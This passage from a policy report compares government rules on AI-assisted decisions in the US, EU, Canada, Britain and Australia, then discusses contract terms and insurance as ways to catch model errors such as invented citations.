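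This is better than counting signatures, but an agency has to classify a system before it knows how carefully busy staff will read its output. A written justification doesn't prove that a reviewer judged independently either, because an official can sincerely cite the application for a conclusion that the model led her to. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had the facts of each case in front of them. Kupor asks agencies to sample the outputs for accuracy, and an agency that also planted errors in some summaries could test whether its reviewers were judging independently.

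### Rules in the EU, Canada, Britain and Australia

The EU's AI Act has the toughest penalties, but its main duties for official decisions do not apply yet. It classes systems as high-risk if they are meant for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, asylum and policing. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, document how the system works and show that it is accurate enough for its purpose. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, keep logs for at least six months and tell people when a system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be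 fined.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm VdA. They were postponed because the technical standards and official guidelines were not ready, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT. There is therefore no record of compliance to examine. The Act also has a version of the principal-basis problem, because a system is not classed as high-risk if it performs only a "preparatory task" and does not profile people. A company selling a tool that condenses asylum interviews might claim this exception, even though the summary affects what the caseworker notices.

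Canada sets a lower threshold in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is covered if it gives an officer a score, a recommendation or even a summary during the process, whoever makes the final decision. Canada would therefore cover the résumé summary that Kupor would exempt after careful human review.

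Before launching an automated decision system, a Canadian federal department must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it, and publish the result. The answers set an impact level, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a final decision by a person. The directive that requires this assessment does not impose fines, and it does not cover some bodies, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes. Canada also keeps a public register of government AI, but an entry does not show that a department tested the system or offered anyone an appeal.

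Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a description of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had been published by January 2025, about a year after the standard became mandatory.

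The Aqua Book is the government's guide to analysis. The Treasury first issued it in 2015, following a review of government modelling prompted by errors that had forced ministers to cancel a rail franchise competition in 2012. It assigns separate roles to the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who does it and someone else who assures its quality. Checking should be proportionate to what is at stake, and the analyst has to tell the decision-maker how uncertain the result is. The guidance applies equally to analysis for a minister and analysis of an individual's case. But it carries no penalties, and the National Audit Office still found weaknesses in departments' modelling in 2022.

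Version 2 of Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect in December 2025. Agencies must name accountable officials and publish a statement about how they use AI. For some uses, they must also keep an internal register, name an owner and assess the impact. These include uses that materially influence administrative decisions and uses that could cause more than insignificant harm to individuals or communities. The policy exempts defence and intelligence bodies and imposes no fines. An audit of the Australian Taxation Office, published before version 2, rated the office's AI governance only partly effective and found that most of its AI models lacked complete data-ethics assessments.

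### A policy draft may trigger none of them

The table applies these rules to three tasks that an official might give a model. The answers are based on an interpretation of the rules' general terms and could change with the details of a particular system.

| Rule | Recommend refusing a benefit | Summarise a claimant's file | Draft a policy or a minister's briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 | Covered if it is a principal basis | Usually not, if the official reads the file herself | Usually not |
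| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Covered | Covered, unless only preparatory | Not high-risk |
| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| UK transparency records | Covered if its influence is significant | Covered if its influence is significant | Usually not |
| UK Aqua Book | Covers the analysis behind the system | Covers any analysis it feeds | Covers the analysis in it |
| Australia's policy | Covered | Covered if its influence is material | Only if it could do enough harm or meets another threshold |

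The main objection to these rules is that they do not cover policy work, as the last column shows. A false claim in a policy paper could help change the rules for every claimant in the country, whereas a wrong label may cause one claimant to lose her benefit. Yet Canada's guide lists research, programme evaluation and drafting as outside the directive, and only encourages departments to comply when a system supports policy decisions.

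Such uses are also hard to see in the inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, so an inventory can show that a department has a chatbot without showing that staff used the chatbot to write part of a regulation.

Under a provision of the AI Act in force since August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Almost any government department could claim this exemption, even if its reviewer missed six invented sources. The duty also doesn't cover confidential briefings, because they aren't published.

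Governments can reasonably argue that officials already have to be accurate, keep records and have their work reviewed, whatever they write with. A rule that applied only to models would miss a false reference that a person copied from someone else's bibliography. The American duty to give reasons doesn't mention AI, but it covers badly sourced policies, as HHS learned in the Hennepin case. In his memo, Vought also reminds agencies to follow OMB's standards for the quality of the information they publish.

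A full impact assessment for every draft would also be absurd. An official put the number of AI users across the US government at more than 3.4 million in May 2026 (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). If each of them used a model for one document a week and spent ten minutes on a form about it, the forms would take about 567,000 hours a week, the working time of some 14,000 people. Most of those documents would be emails and meeting notes.

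American agencies have to keep only some of what they type into a model and what it answers. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, explains which material they must keep. Material counts as a federal record if, for example, officials rely on it in a decision or circulate it. The explanations that DOGE pasted into its list of humanities grants would qualify. Unused answers and rough notes that nobody circulates usually do not count.

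Suppose an official asks a chatbot for evidence on home insulation, copies two paragraphs into a draft policy and sends it to her colleagues. The draft is a record. If she saved the chat in the agency's system, it may count as an "intermediary" record, which the agency can destroy once the document it helped create exists. If she left the chat on the chatbot's website, the agency may never have legally received it. If someone later discovers that a source was invented, the file may show who sent the draft but not what she asked the model. The guidance doesn't address an agency's separate duty to preserve evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but most drafting errors never lead to one.

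Officials' ordinary duties also require accuracy, but they don't require anyone to look up the references. The Aqua Book comes closest, because it requires someone other than the analyst to assure the work, but a department that ignores it faces no sanction. Governments could narrow this gap without requiring a form for every email if the duties applied to particular kinds of documents rather than to every use of a model. For example, a government could require someone to open every source cited in a published policy or proposed regulation, and to keep the prompts behind any passage a model wrote.

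### What buyers can put in a contract

A contract can require checks that no government rule imposes, and unlike most of the rules, it can make a breach expensive. In the United States, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) governs how agencies buy language models. It implements an executive order that calls for models to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes putting accuracy first and acknowledging uncertainty. *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, by Fiddler AI, which has an interest in selling AI monitoring, says that contracts must make both principles a condition of payment and let the agency terminate if the seller breaks them. Models under free open-source licences are exempt, though OMB advises agencies to check them before use.

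Every model sometimes states falsehoods, so a promise of truthful output is hard to enforce unless the parties agree on a test and an acceptable error rate. Suppose a contract allows 1% of answers to be wrong and the agency tests the model on 1,000 questions. A model that exactly meets the standard will make ten errors on average, but by chance it will make 16 or more about 5% of the time. The contract could therefore treat 16 or more errors as a breach, with little risk of penalising a seller who met the standard. Writing such terms takes expertise. Officials at five American agencies told GAO, Congress's audit office, that contract terms and early testing were among their key challenges in buying AI.

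These terms cover models that the government buys, and contracts with consultants need different ones. Canada requires bidders to disclose how they plan to use AI, which helps a buyer choose between bids but may miss uses that staff decide on later. Deloitte's staff, for example, started using AI for the Australian report's citations about seven months into the job. A duty to report each new use during the contract would have covered that.

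Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had already published model clauses in March 2025, four months before Deloitte delivered the report. Buyers could use them to require suppliers to seek approval for using AI, keep records of its use and remain responsible for the result. But the clauses bind a supplier only if the buyer puts them in the contract. The government's AI plan of November 2025, published after the scandal, promised to set clearer expectations for outside providers.

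Disclosure helps the client find errors but doesn't entitle it to compensation for them. A warranty, or contractual promise, that every cited work exists and supports the claim attached to it would help more. The client would have to prove that the promise was false and that it suffered a loss, but not that the consultant was careless. The parties can remove the need to prove loss by agreeing on a repayment in advance, although English and Australian courts may refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest in accurate work.

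The client can also reserve the right to audit the consultant's prompts and logs. Consultants may resist because the logs can contain other clients' information. The right has no effect unless the client uses it.

The cheapest protection may be for the client to hold back the last payment until it has checked the report. At three minutes per reference, one person at the Australian department could have looked up all of the roughly 140 references in Deloitte's report in about seven hours. If the department had done this before paying the final instalment, it would have caught the errors before publication and could have refused the payment instead of asking for a refund.

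### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Companies usually rely on insurance when they have to compensate someone, but some insurers no longer want to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts the forms many American insurers use, made available standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. These policies cover bodily injury, property damage and a few other harms, including defamation. One version of the exclusion applies to all of these, and a narrower one applies only to defamation and similar claims. The wording is optional, so two companies with the same chatbot can have very different protection.

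The exclusions matter more for a false accusation than for a misquoted fare. Even without them, general liability policies rarely covered a customer's purely financial loss, so a company in Air Canada's position would have gained little from having such a policy. But if a shop's chatbot falsely told a caller that a named supplier had been convicted of fraud, the shop's policy might once have covered the supplier's defamation claim. With the exclusion, the shop would have to pay for its own defence and any damages.

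Professional liability insurance normally covers claims over bad advice, and directors have separate cover for claims about how they run a company. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted an exclusion for both kinds of policy that applies to almost any use of AI. A consultant whose policy included it could lose cover for a whole report because a model had formatted the footnotes. A policy that doesn't mention AI leaves room for argument over whether the insurer meant to accept the risk.

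Broad exclusions can also discourage companies from keeping good records. If an insurer covers mistakes made by a person but not those made by a model, a log that identifies the model as the source is evidence against the company's claim. The company then has less reason to keep the log, even though it would let the company find and correct other affected cases.

Insurers are cautious partly because many customers use the same few models. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a £1 million loss in a year, should expect to pay £10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than £20 million only about once in 600 years. But if all the companies depend on one model that fails everyone at once, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year.

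### Policies that cover a model's mistakes

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer first assesses how well the tool works.

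This kind of policy insures against deterioration, not against errors the company knew about when it bought the tool. For example, if 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong in the original assessment and 15% are wrong later, the policy may cover losses from the decline. If the rate stays at 5%, the company has to pay for the errors itself. The Home Office would have had the same difficulty insuring its asylum summaries, because it already knew that 9% of them were faulty.

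Insurers can change how companies work by demanding safeguards before they offer cover. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many cyber insurers began requiring customers to protect accounts with a second form of identification besides a password. An insurer covering AI agents could require tests on past cases, human approval for large payments and a way to switch off a faulty agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits against it.

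A premium discount encourages checks only if it is large enough to make them worthwhile. If testing costs a company £50,000 a year and reduces its premium by £10,000, it will test only if it expects to avoid at least £40,000 of uninsured losses or if the insurer refuses cover otherwise. Insurers also need data to decide which checks deserve a discount. They have decades of claims for house fires but very few for AI errors, and they learn nothing from losses that companies absorb without reporting. AI cover is too new for anyone to know whether its conditions reduce errors or mainly produce more paperwork.

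Most pressure from insurers does not reach government departments directly. The British government generally bears its own losses instead of buying commercial insurance, and Australian federal agencies use a government-run fund. A department can ask a consulting firm to carry insurance that covers AI errors, which gives the firm's insurer a reason to ask how it checks its references. But liability insurance pays only when someone has a valid claim, so it does not compensate people who are harmed by a badly sourced policy and have no one to sue.
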